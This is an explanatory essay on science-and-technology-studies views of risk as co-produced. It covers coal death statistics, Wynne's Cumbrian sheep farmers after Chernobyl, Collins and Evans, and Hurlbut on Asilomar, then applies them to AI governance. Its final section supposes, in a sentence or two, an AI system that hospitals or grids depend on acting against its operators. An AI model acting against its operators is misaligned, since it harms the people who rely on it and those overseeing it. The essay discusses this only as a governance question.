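# Risk as Co-Produced: Jasanoff, Wynne, Hurlbut and Stirling, and the Application of Their Work to AI

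## What it means to say that risk is co-produced

Co-production is an idea from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and how these and society shape one another. Applied to risk, it means that the ways of measuring a danger develop together with the institutions that use the measurements, and that both reflect choices about what matters and to whom. Scholars developed the idea by studying chemicals, nuclear power and biotechnology, and have since applied it to artificial intelligence.

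Sheila Jasanoff, of Harvard University, formulated the best-known version of co-production and has spent decades comparing how different countries regulate the same technologies. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, did fieldwork with sheep farmers in Cumbria, where government scientists had overlooked what the farmers knew about their own land. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, studies how scientists' visions of the future affect who gets a say over new technology. Andy Stirling, a policy researcher at the University of Sussex, is known for a matrix that separates calculable risk from other ways of not knowing what will happen.

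### The model they argue against

The standard technical definition of risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If an accident that would kill fifty people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the risk is 0.05 expected deaths a year. A one-in-twenty yearly chance of a single death gives the same figure. The formula works for any harm, but only once somebody has decided which harms to count and in what units.

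This definition comes with a model of policymaking in which scientists assess the risk and politicians then decide what to do about it. The model is usually traced to the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), commonly called the Red Book, whose principles the Environmental Protection Agency says it still follows. Congress had asked for the study after bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The committee defined risk assessment as using the factual base to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and risk management as weighing policy alternatives in light of the assessment and of economic, social and political concerns. Assessment had up to four steps. For a suspected carcinogen, the assessor asks whether the chemical causes cancer, how the probability of cancer changes with the dose, and how much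 of the chemical people take in, then describes the resulting risk and its uncertainty.

The committee thought that these steps involved policy. Researchers had firmly linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, while some 1,500 substances had reportedly caused it in animals. An assessor has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects of low doses in people from the effects of high doses in animals, and the data often do not show which model is right. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and asked agencies to write them down in uniform guidelines. It wanted a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors and managers needed to talk to each other.

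Jasanoff's *Citizens At Risk* (2002) describes the widely cited American recommendation as calling for strict separation, which goes further than the 1983 text. But Jasanoff and the committee do disagree. The committee thought judgement was needed mainly where there were gaps in the evidence, and expected more and better data to reduce that need. Jasanoff holds that values enter earlier, in framing, which is the choice of what a problem is about and therefore which harms, people and alternatives an assessor considers at all. If she is right, values should affect an assessment even where the data have no gaps.

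### Coal: one set of deaths, two trends

Coal mining is a fair test because its deaths are recorded directly rather than inferred from animal studies. In *The Psychology of risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic uses an example from Crouch and Wilson (1982) to point out that between 1950 and 1970 coal mines became much less risky in accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly riskier in deaths per employee.

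*Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, the official count of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011* gives output as 560.4 million short tons in 1950 and 612.7 million in 1970. The rates below are calculated from these federal figures.

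| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Deaths per million short tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |
| Short tons per miner | 1,160 | 4,241 | +266% |

Deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner. Because tons per miner rose about 3.7 times, deaths per ton could fall even while a miner's chance of dying in a given year went up.

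The second of these trends depends on which years are compared. With 1971 as the end year, the rate is 1.27 deaths per 1,000 miners, which would be a fall, and five-year averages centred on 1950 and 1970 give 1.54 and 1.55, which is hardly any change. Slovic's "marginally" is about as strong as the evidence allows. The choice of years is a statistical matter, since a longer average is better evidence of a trend, but no further data could settle whether to measure deaths per ton or per miner. Slovic observes that someone who must secure a certain amount of coal for the nation has reason to count deaths per ton, while a labour leader has reason to count deaths per worker.

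Other measures reflect other values. Loss of life expectancy gives more weight to the death of a young person than to the death of an old one. A count of deaths weights the two equally, and it also treats people who chose an activity and profited from it the same as people who had the hazard forced on them. Slovic adds that treating all deaths as equal is also a value judgement. Publishing every measure and letting readers choose would be an improvement, but a regulator who has to rank coal against another fuel, or declare whether the mines have become safer, must still decide how much each measure counts.

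### Beck's risk society, and where Jasanoff leaves it

In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986 and in English in 1992, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that modern risks are by-products of progress, because the industries that create wealth also create radiation, chemical residues and polluted air. People often cannot see, smell or taste these hazards, so they learn of them through scientific instruments and theories about what causes what, and those theories can be challenged. Beck concluded that modern societies fight over how risks are defined, because the definition settles whether a danger officially exists and who has to answer for it. Science helps create these hazards, and it is also used to detect them and to argue over how to define them.

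Jasanoff accepts much of Beck's account. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), she builds on his view that risk is inseparable from progress to argue for methods that admit the limits of prediction. In her 2002 article, she credits Beck with identifying why expert assurances no longer convinced the public: a history of overconfident predictions, unacknowledged uncertainties and undisclosed value judgements had taught people to ask for more accountability. She is more guarded about the idea that modern risks level class differences. She agrees that wealth offers no sure protection against these risks, but notes that in many settings people's vulnerability still depends on their social and economic position.

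Jasanoff departs further from Beck in her treatment of nations. Beck wrote about modernity in general, whereas her comparisons show modern countries with access to the same science reaching different conclusions. (She directs this point at grand narratives of modernisation, without naming Beck as the target.) In January 2001 Britain's House of Lords voted overwhelmingly to endorse creating embryos for research, and that July the US House of Representatives voted to ban all cloning, including cloning for therapy. The positions were nearly reversed on genetically modified food, which the British public resisted and American regulators and consumers accepted. The United States acted faster than Europe on airborne lead and chlorofluorocarbons but slower on sulphur emissions. A comparison of four countries' chemical regulation in the 1980s found that European governments gave carcinogens less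 priority than the United States did.

These cases are good evidence that scientific findings alone do not determine a country's policy on risk, but weaker evidence about what else does. Jasanoff points to political culture, such as the American habits of litigation and quantification, and rejects the view that protectionism or disregard for science explains national differences. But the United States also led the world in growing genetically modified crops, so its farmers and seed companies had money at stake. Comparing outcomes cannot easily separate the effect of that financial interest from the effect of political culture.

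### Co-production, and a case from air pollution

In *States of Knowledge* (2004), an essay collection she edited, Jasanoff defined co-production as the idea that how people know and represent the world is inseparable from how they choose to live in it. Knowledge and social order form together and support each other. Politics influences science, without necessarily distorting it, and science influences politics. A government cannot regulate something that nobody has defined or measured, and researchers often do that work because a government needs it for regulation.

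The history of the American rules on fine particles illustrates co-production. Jasanoff recounted part of it in 2003 as an example of growing demands for accountability, which it illustrates equally well.

The co-production of risk begins with definitions. The air had always contained particles of every size, but setting a legal limit on "fine particulate matter" required deciding which sizes counted. Jasanoff lists fine particulate matter among the objects that advisory committees had to define for regulators, along with the "maximally-exposed person", a hypothetical person living near a pollution source. Defining that person means deciding, for example, whether they live at the factory fence for a lifetime or for ten years. Such decisions are partly technical and partly about whom the rule should protect.

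The Six Cities Study, by scientists at the Harvard School of Public Health, examined the health effects of fine particles, and in 1997 the EPA relied heavily on its results to justify a stringent air-quality standard. Because costly regulation now rested on the study, opponents wanted the underlying data. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby used a spending bill to require public access to the data from all federally funded research. After scientists protested, the White House budget office narrowed the requirement to research that agencies rely on in making policy.

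By the end, American law treated studies used by regulators as a separate class of science with its own disclosure rules. The need to regulate had helped to define an object of research, the research had supported a regulation, and the regulation had changed the terms on which scientists do research of that kind. The case counts against the view that finished knowledge is handed to an institution that is already fully formed, but a single case cannot refute a sceptic who calls all this ordinary politics with some science in it.

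### Three claims that need separating

Writers on co-production often treat three claims as one. The first is that definitions of risk contain value judgments. The coal figures establish this, at least for fatality risks, and someone could accept it without having heard of co-production. The second is that knowledge and institutions form together. This claim has to be supported with historical cases, and it may hold more strongly in some fields than in others.

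The third is that affected people should therefore take part in assessing risks, and the "therefore" hides a step. Claims about what assessments contain, or about how institutions came to be, do not by themselves imply anything about who ought to do the assessing. Set out in full, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Assessments of risk contain choices of value.
2. People have a right to take part in the choices of value that affect them.
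3. Elected officials, and the rules they publish, do not satisfy that right.
4. Therefore affected people should take part in assessments of risk.

Jasanoff states the second premise explicitly in the 2002 article, where she calls participation a fundamental right of democratic citizenship and extends that right to the production of scientific assessments. The third premise gets less attention and is easier to doubt. A defender of the Red Book could grant that choosing whether to measure risk per ton or per miner is political, and conclude that a legislature should make that choice in a published guideline and then leave the calculations to experts. To answer this objection, one has to show that such choices are too numerous, or too deeply buried in technical work, for a legislature to find them all in advance.

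Another argument for including affected people, which does not depend on rights, is that they know things experts do not and so make assessments better. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Jasanoff concedes that even timely participation does not necessarily improve decisions, and that openness can intensify a controversy because each side uses the data to attack the other's position.

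The second claim also complicates the third. In *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) criticize much work on public engagement for treating "the public" as something that exists before anyone consults it. In their view, a participation exercise helps create the public it consults through its choice of issue, format and participants. "Affected people" is therefore not a neutral description. In the case of coal, it might mean the miners, the households that burn the coal or the people who breathe the smoke, and choosing whom to invite already involves some framing.

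### The objection from relativism

To many scientists, this sounds like a denial of plain facts. Methane explodes in a mine whatever people call it, and a carcinogen can cause cancer whether or not a committee has classified it as one. They object that if risk is a product of society, then a society could make itself safe by changing its vocabulary, and no risk assessment could be more accurate than another.

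The usual reply separates danger from risk. Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that danger is real but risk is socially constructed. On this reading, co-production concerns how people select hazards for attention, measure them and compare them, not whether the hazards exist. That 643 miners died in 1950 is a fact whichever measure is used, but the choice of measure affects whether their industry looks safer twenty years later.

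The reply seems sound, but its defenders sometimes claim more than it supports. Slovic also writes, in *The Psychology of risk*, that there is no such thing as "objective risk", and the coal case does not support so strong a claim. Once somebody has chosen deaths per thousand miners as the measure, the figure for 1950 is 1.33, and anyone who says it is 3 is wrong. Estimates that depend on models, like those for low doses of a chemical, are less certain, but they too can be better or worse. Jasanoff relies on this in her own criticisms. She objects, for example, that toxicity testing treats each chemical as if people met it alone. In calling that premise "demonstrably faulty", she appeals to a fact about exposure that is true whether or not any regulator has a category for it.

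## Wynne's fieldwork with Cumbrian sheep farmers

Experts can be as wrong about how people live as about a chemical, and those people may notice the error first. The standard example comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain in May 1986 brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne asked why the hill farmers there came to distrust the scientists who advised them.

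The study rests on more than 50 interviews, each lasting one to two hours, with farmers and their wives, farmers' representatives, scientists and officials of the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF). Two fieldworkers, Peter and Jean Williams, conducted most of them, and Wynne joined about a dozen. They taped the conversations, went back to several people to see whether their beliefs had changed, and attended public meetings and livestock markets. Interviews like these are good evidence of how people reason but poor evidence of how common a view is, so "many farmers" in Wynne's account does not refer to a known proportion.

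### From three weeks to twenty-six years

The legal scholar Waldman (2026) recounts the early reassurances in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*. On 6 May the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that the radioactive cloud posed no risk to health in the United Kingdom. A week later he said that people could regard the incident as over by the end of that week. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that on the same day MAFF found Cumbrian lamb containing 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the official limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second).

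On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks. Farmers could tolerate this, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. But on 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. Hill farms have little valley grass and must sell their lambs before it runs out, so whole flocks now faced starvation.

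From 18 August, farmers could sell contaminated sheep marked with paint, but nobody could slaughter these sheep until they had passed a later test. The price of marked sheep collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to clear and resold them at a good profit. Government scientists advised the hill farmers to wait before selling, saying that caesium levels would soon fall. Farmers who took this advice missed the period in which they had to sell to qualify for compensation.

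The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012. (Waldman gives July, but the BBC report cited for it is dated 1 June.) They ended largely because the Food Standards Agency, by then responsible for food safety, changed its measure. It stopped relying on the caesium in a kilogram of meat and estimated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of the meat. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, below the reference level of 1. As with deaths per ton and deaths per miner, the choice of measure affected whether there was a problem.

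Accounts differ on how many farms the ban covered. For June 1986 Nisbet lists 1,670 farms in England, 5,100 in Wales, 2,900 in Scotland and 122 in Northern Ireland, a total of 9,792, though her text says about 9,000. Wynne gives over 4,000 for Britain, and for Cumbria about 500 at first and 150 within three months. The date may explain some of the national gap, since the July ban covered a smaller area than the June one, but it cannot explain the gap for Cumbria, where both figures describe the original area. Nisbet's breakdown is more detailed and is probably the better guide to June. Nisbet and Wynne agree more closely on how many farms remained restricted. Nisbet reports that the number in England and Wales had fallen by around 90 per cent by August 1990, and a fall of that size in England alone would leave 167, close to Wynne's 150 for Cumbria.

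### The error about soil

The three-week forecast was based on the rate at which lambs excrete caesium, which is fast enough to halve its concentration about every 12 days. Three weeks should therefore remove about 70 per cent of it, so even a lamb that started at 3,300 becquerels per kilogram would finish below the limit.

The calculation holds only if the lamb stops eating caesium. Government scientists expected that it would, based on research on alkaline clay, where rain washes caesium off the grass and clay particles bind it, so new grass grows clean. But the Cumbrian fells are mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays chemically mobile. Roots take it up into the grass, and the lambs keep eating more caesium as they excrete the old. Scientists had studied erosion and how deep substances sink in this kind of soil, but not chemical mobility. The government scientists took about two years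 to find the mistake.

Waldman writes that the farmers warned the scientists about the soil. But in Wynne's 1992 paper, it is ecologists who say they gave such a warning. They told him afterwards that an advisory system dominated by physicists had ignored them. If they are right, the most damaging mistake in the affair was that one group of scientists did not listen to another, and wider consultation among scientists might have prevented it.

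### What the farmers knew, and what they believed

The farmers knew about sheep and grazing. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but one farmer said the pasture would be "reduced to a desert in days". Another recalled an official who expected sheep to eat straw.

The best-known example is a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on plots of fellside, fenced sheep into each plot, and compared them with sheep on untreated land. Farmers warned that animals used to roaming open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. But according to a footnote in the same paper, the scientists who published the results agreed that the sheep had lost weight and suggested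 that the bentonite itself might be the cause. Wynne does not give the weights of fenced sheep on untreated plots, which would help to settle the matter. The farmers' warning was sensible and the scientists should have checked it, but the evidence that it was correct is weaker than retellings suggest.

The farmers had weaker grounds for their views about where the caesium came from. The restricted area formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing complex on the coast, formerly called Windscale. A reactor fire there in 1957 had spread caesium and iodine over much the same hills. Many farmers told the interviewers, usually in confidence, that Sellafield was at least partly to blame. They cited the restricted area's closeness to the complex, the secrecy after the fire, and the steam from the cooling towers, which seemed to meet the fells just where the contamination was worst.

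Scientists answered by measuring the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. This ratio rises as the material ages, because caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years and caesium-134 of about two (Wynne's paper wrongly has less than one). The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material. At public meetings, the scientists said that the readings ruled out Sellafield as the source. Wynne reports a later admission that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources that included weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

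A mixture of caesium from Chernobyl and Sellafield is easily mistaken for Chernobyl fallout alone. If each contributed equal amounts of caesium-137, the combined ratio would be about 3.3 to one, much nearer to the Chernobyl figure. The farmers were right that the official account left out older contamination. But not all of the half that did not come from Chernobyl came from Sellafield, and the figure is not evidence for the theory about the steam.

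Farmers also asked MAFF for measurements taken on the fell tops before 1986. MAFF sent them data from after the accident, and then data from the coast. The farmers concluded that officials were either hiding the measurements or had never taken any. Nisbet writes that nobody had taken any in the uplands near the plant, which suggests neglect rather than concealment.

### Judging the institution along with the information

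When interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the isotope readings, the farmers often talked about the 1957 fire. Wynne came to see this as their answer, though the interviewers at first thought the farmers had missed the question, because the same kind of institution had misled people before. Most farmers couldn't check a gamma-ray spectrum themselves, but they could see whether earlier predictions had come true, whether the scientists admitted mistakes, and who employed the scientists. One farmer watched a MAFF monitor find 13 or 14 sheep over the limit, test them again and get the number down to three. After that, official statements that didn't mention uncertainty were harder to believe.

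Wynne also concludes that the advice relied on unstated assumptions about farming. Telling farmers to wait made sense only if a hill farm could wait, and treating a whole valley as one unit made sense only if its farms were alike, or, as one farmer put it, if "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". This supports the idea of co-production, since the scientific categories and the administrative rules simplified the farms in the same way and made each other look reasonable.

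Wynne also argues that trust depends on people's social ties. *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"* (Wynne, 2008) describes a farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield. Blaming the plant threatened the farmer's ties with family and neighbours, but his farming friends further away did blame it. He told Wynne openly that he was torn.

A comparison within the case supports Wynne's account of trust better than the failed forecast does. Scientists at the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a local research station, dealt with the same farmers about the same contamination, and both Wynne and Nisbet report that they earned a reputation for listening and being open about uncertainty. If ignorance of science had caused the farmers' distrust, they should have distrusted these scientists too. But the scientists also lived in the area, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

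### Were the farmers laypeople?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) accept Wynne's facts but reject the lesson that many readers took from them. They argue that the farmers were a small group of specialists, not laypeople, whose knowledge was as esoteric as any scientist's and who lacked only certificates. In their account, the farmers had "contributory expertise", enough skill to contribute to the work itself. The scientists lacked "interactional expertise", the ability to talk competently with specialists in a field without practising in it. They could have acquired it by learning from the farmers, or a go-between such as a Greenpeace scientist could have supplied it.

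Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate expertise from having a stake. In it, London financiers buy the farms as a weekend resort just before the accident and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers own the sheep and bear the losses, but know nothing useful about fencing them. Collins and Evans therefore take the case to support consulting more kinds of specialist, but not a general public right to help settle technical questions.

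They add a case in which they think the public should have had less influence. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask in front of television cameras, and its chairman invited viewers to conclude that transporting spent fuel was safe. Other experts noticed that the wagon under the flask had no wheels and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Viewers had no way of knowing that wheels or rails could have made the collision more dangerous.

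The replies, published in the same journal in June 2003, included Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave* and Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. Restating his position in 2008, Wynne denied ever having claimed that the public knows better than scientists on technical questions. He was concerned with the earlier step of deciding what the issue is, in which he holds that every citizen is qualified to take part. Anyone who asks "what are the risks?" has already decided that the issue is risk. Collins and Evans would leave such decisions to political institutions, but Wynne thinks this fails in practice because officials present the choice of issue as part of the science. In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) give a related reason for doubting that expertise can be sorted out before politics begins. They hold that producing facts for governing already involves value judgements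 about how to deploy expertise.

Collins and Evans seem to be right about the farmers' warnings on fences and valley grass, which a random Londoner could not have given. The farmers' doubts about Sellafield are harder for Collins and Evans to explain. They credit the farmers with "discrimination", a skill in judging whom to believe that came from years of dealing with the plant. But it takes no special skill to ask why nobody had measured the fells after the 1957 fire. The answer mattered technically because, without those measurements, scientists had no baseline in 1986 and had to argue from isotope ratios. An earlier decision about what was worth measuring had limited what any specialist could later show.

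The two sides are closer now than the titles of their 2003 papers suggest. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) agree that values are part of science in practice and that scientists should do no more than advise policymakers. They still disagree with Wynne about whether one can separate the technical part of a decision and reserve it for specialists.

### What a single failure can establish

The Cumbrian case became famous because the experts were wrong. A case chosen for that reason can refute a general claim, such as that people distrust official science only because they do not understand it, and can reveal a mechanism that researchers can look for elsewhere. It cannot show how often local knowledge corrects experts, because that would require counting the cases in which the experts were right and the local people wrong. The interviews also took place after the forecasts had failed,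 when both farmers and ecologists had reason to remember their warnings as clearer than they had been.

The later history also doesn't show that participation solves such problems quickly. In 1997 radiation scientists discussed alternatives to the restrictions with farmers, their unions, park authorities and others. The participants rejected many proposals, for instance because they might harm the landscape or the reputation of upland lamb, and the restrictions stayed for another fifteen years. Nisbet, who co-wrote a report on the exercise, values it for producing robust decisions and credits farmers' involvement in the monitoring with restoring their dignity. These benefits are real, but they are different from more accurate forecasts.

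### From physicists to software engineers

Waldman applies the case to technology policy, where technologists and politicians present experience of building and coding systems as the knowledge policymakers need. The essay compares Cumbria with an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 that was twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone, and one of its 23 crew died that September. Waldman argues that in both cases governments relied on physicists for problems that also involved weather, soil, animals and people's work. Waldman asks whether a computer science degree should give anyone priority in making AI policy, and answers that expertise in a technology can be quite different from the knowledge needed to make good policy about it. Waldman still grants that setting a danger zone takes nuclear physics.

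Waldman also argues for precaution, but the Cumbrian case supports that lesson less well. The ban was itself a precaution, and it harmed the farmers. Tests on more than 11,000 carcasses in 1989 found none above the limit, and the Food Standards Agency eventually judged the restrictions out of proportion to the risk. It would have helped the farmers in 1986 to be told honestly that nobody knew how long the ban would last.

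The analogy with AI needs a group that corresponds to the farmers. Waldman quotes a list of people with relevant expertise that includes community advocates, labour organisers, critical scholars and third-party auditors. Most of them are more like the go-between whom Collins and Evans recommended than like the farmers. People who live under algorithmic police surveillance, whom Waldman mentions in a note, are a closer match. They may know, for example, why an address generates so many emergency calls, a pattern that a developer looking at the data could easily misinterpret. Nurses or benefits clerks who use an AI system every day are in a similar position. Collins and Evans offer further candidates from computing, namely the "lead users" whom companies consult about their products and hackers, whose expertise is equally real but less welcome to the companies.

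All these people know about systems already in use. Many arguments over AI concern harms that nobody has experienced, including existential risk, the risk that humanity is wiped out or permanently loses its prospects. But the Cumbrian case suggests that practical knowledge can still be partly useful in a new situation. The farmers had never managed a flock under a caesium ban, but they could predict what would happen to the grass if they kept their lambs, because they understood the system the hazard had entered. Similarly, people who run hospitals or power grids could say a good deal about what would fail first if an AI system they depended on stopped working or acted against them.

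They could not tell from what they know how likely an AI system is to act against its operators, just as the farmers could not tell from knowing sheep how caesium behaves in peat. The government needed ecologists for that. The corresponding knowledge for AI would have to come largely from people who study and test the systems, many of them engineers. Engineers therefore have a strong claim to be heard on how AI systems behave, but a weaker one on what would follow in a hospital or a police force. Where nobody has relevant experience, the public's knowledge cannot justify including them, so the case has to rest on Wynne's other argument, that citizens are entitled to help decide which questions the experts should answer.

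## Hurlbut's history of Asilomar and studies of AI risk narratives

In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how research on recombinant DNA should continue. Citizens had almost no part in choosing the questions discussed. Many scientists remember the meeting as a model of responsible self-government. Hurlbut argues that scientists and officials use this memory politically, to settle who should speak first about a new technology. Later writers have extended his argument to AI.

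Hurlbut uses the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, Jasanoff's term for a vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that people hold collectively, express in public and build into institutions. Scholars have since applied the term to feared futures as well. A prediction in a magazine becomes an imaginary only when ministries, laboratories and courts plan around it, and their plans make that future look more natural. The concept is a form of co-production that emphasizes expectations rather than measurements.

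### What the 1975 meeting discussed

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that such hybrids might escape and spread. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg published a letter asking researchers to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference could discuss them. Aparicio de Narváez (2019), in *‘Accept no limits’*, a thesis on the engineering of artificial organisms, points out that the committee proposed only a partial postponement, although people usually call it a moratorium.

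Only four non-scientists had a role at the Asilomar meeting, including one whose recollections appear in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Their job was to warn the biologists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Aparicio de Narváez, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, reports that nobody represented ecology, evolutionary genetics, social science or ethics. The organisers invited one member of a public-interest organisation, who could not come. Some scientists who opposed the research stayed away and sent an open letter calling for direct public involvement.

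The biologist David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the technique's biosecurity implications and its social and ethical consequences. The participants also left aside the deliberate release of engineered organisms, such as crops, because they felt unable to assess or manage its risks reliably.

That left the question of how to keep an organism inside the laboratory. The answer was a scheme with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Biological containment means working with organisms that cannot survive outside the laboratory. For example, researchers developed a strain of *E. coli* that could not make an essential component of its cell wall and would not find it outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

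### Hurlbut's argument

Hurlbut's *Remembering the Future* (2015), a chapter in a book that Jasanoff co-edited, offers an explanation of why people still invoke Asilomar. In a passage that Aparicio de Narváez quotes, Hurlbut writes that the story crystallises an imaginary of "governable emergence", in which science drives change while law only reacts and possibly gets in the way. Anyone who accepts that picture will conclude that only people at the research frontier can see what is coming, and that they should therefore say which dangers are realistic. Everyone else has to wait for these experts to identify something to react to. Even if the experts act in good faith, this arrangement gives them control over when a public debate starts and what it is about.

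*CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Hurlbut published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the political case in full. CRISPR is a cheap and precise method of editing genes. Berg, Baltimore and others had just called for a moratorium on using it to make heritable changes in people, and the American science academies were planning a summit with Asilomar as the precedent. The essay starts from Berg's claim in 2008 that the 1975 Asilomar meeting let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and her co-authors argue that this claim assumes scientists have a right to continue their research and that only a technically defined danger can justify restraint. Both assumptions are political positions that the participants at Asilomar did not debate.

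The essay then traces the effects of the narrow definition of risk outside the laboratory. If the danger is accidental escape, contained research needs little further oversight, and the Reagan administration accordingly chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering but not the process. When companies began planting genetically modified crops, disputes broke out over ecology, patents, farmers' livelihoods and food security, none of which the biologists had discussed. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff and her co-authors interpret these conflicts as citizens reopening the subjects that Asilomar had closed. They add that such opposition usually reflects different ideas about how to live with a technology, though experts tend to attribute it to ignorance.

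Insulin is a medical example that involved no safety scare. It was the first major medical product of recombinant DNA, and 35 years later some Americans still could not afford it, a problem that no level of containment addresses.

The essay calls for a wider range of people to help set the agenda, and for a process that revisits its original questions as experience accumulates. Europeans, for instance, won a right to have search engines remove outdated links only after some 20 years of living with the internet, because nobody could have known at the start what a permanent record would be like. The essay also argues that refusal must be a real option. In 2011, 11 members of Germany's national ethics council recommended a complete ban on genetic testing of embryos before implantation, and even the 13 in the majority would allow it only under strict conditions.

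### How well the history supports him

In *Taking responsibility* (2025), an essay in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, Hurlbut writes that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a time but has in the end bred "reactive distrust". Some American evidence supports this. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the Asilomar scientists were making public policy "in private", and the NIH added a few public representatives to its advisory committee under threat of legislation.

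The international evidence fits less well with the claim that self-regulation breeds distrust. *From experiments of concern to groups of concern* compares how the United States and Britain govern synthetic biology, and finds that Americans refer back to Asilomar while the British refer back to the fight over genetically modified crops. If the claim were right, distrust should have been greatest in the United States, yet American consumers accepted genetically modified food and British consumers resisted it. *CRISPR Democracy* offers a partial answer, that Asilomar included only a few Europeans and nobody from the developing world. But Britain had also just been through the BSE crisis, in which ministers gave false assurances about beef, and that alone could explain much of the resistance.

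In 2004, Berg defended the narrow agenda, saying that in 1975 the hazards were immediate while the ethical dilemmas were still far off, and that hundreds of millions of experiments had since taken place without documented harm to public health. That safety record is a good answer to anyone who thinks the biologists underestimated the danger of laboratory work. It doesn't show that the guidelines prevented harm, since the experiments may have been safe all along, and it doesn't address Hurlbut's complaint about who made the decision.

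The influence of the memory of Asilomar is also hard to measure. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, who led the planning of an anniversary meeting, distinguishes three rival memories of 1975: a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, and a self-serving attempt to avoid regulation. Some of the scientists whom Aparicio de Narváez interviewed had not heard of the conference. He takes this as a sign of how deeply scientists have absorbed its assumptions. He may be right, but the claim is difficult to test if both remembering and forgetting the conference count as evidence for it.

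Scientists who would welcome more law raise a different objection. In interviews for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, a biotechnology expert said the problem was that "we can't get anyone else to govern us", and another respondent said that self-governance was the only kind of governance that seemed to be happening in AI. Hurlbut could reply that legislators hold back because they share the belief that law must wait for science. That may be right, though lobbying and legislative gridlock would produce the same result.

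### Acting earlier

One obvious remedy for involving the public too late is to start sooner. Anticipatory governance means trying to steer a technology early by exploring its possible futures before anyone knows its effects. David Guston and colleagues developed it at Arizona State University, largely through work on nanotechnology. They combined foresight exercises, such as writing scenarios, with public engagement and with social scientists working alongside researchers in the laboratory. They aimed to prepare for several futures rather than predict one. Guston had also studied Asilomar and, according to Aparicio de Narváez, concluded that its procedures for reaching consensus shaped its decisions.

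Hurlbut's argument implies that involving the public early is not enough. If technologists describe the plausible futures and citizens then say how they feel about them, experts still decide which futures are discussed. To avoid his criticism, an exercise would have to let citizens propose their own futures and question what the technology is for.

Miles Brundage made an early attempt to bring this tradition to AI in his doctoral dissertation at Arizona State, completed in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public. He explored expert elicitation, scenario planning and formal modelling as ways to make AI governance more anticipatory. Expert elicitation means asking specialists what they expect, so it is open to Hurlbut's objection unless other people help choose the questions.

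A broader meeting may also produce weaker commitments. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the anniversary meeting, which drew 300 people from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and Indigenous organisations, and put bioweapons on the agenda. It ended with 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10 per cent of voters. In 1975 the scientists had promised to restrain themselves, and the NIH could turn that promise into a rule. The entreaties were requests for others to act, so they gave regulators no such promise to work with. This one comparison can't prove that breadth weakens commitment, since the 2025 meeting also lacked a single urgent question. But critics of the 1975 agenda need to consider that its narrowness may have made agreement possible.

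### Asilomar for AI, 2017

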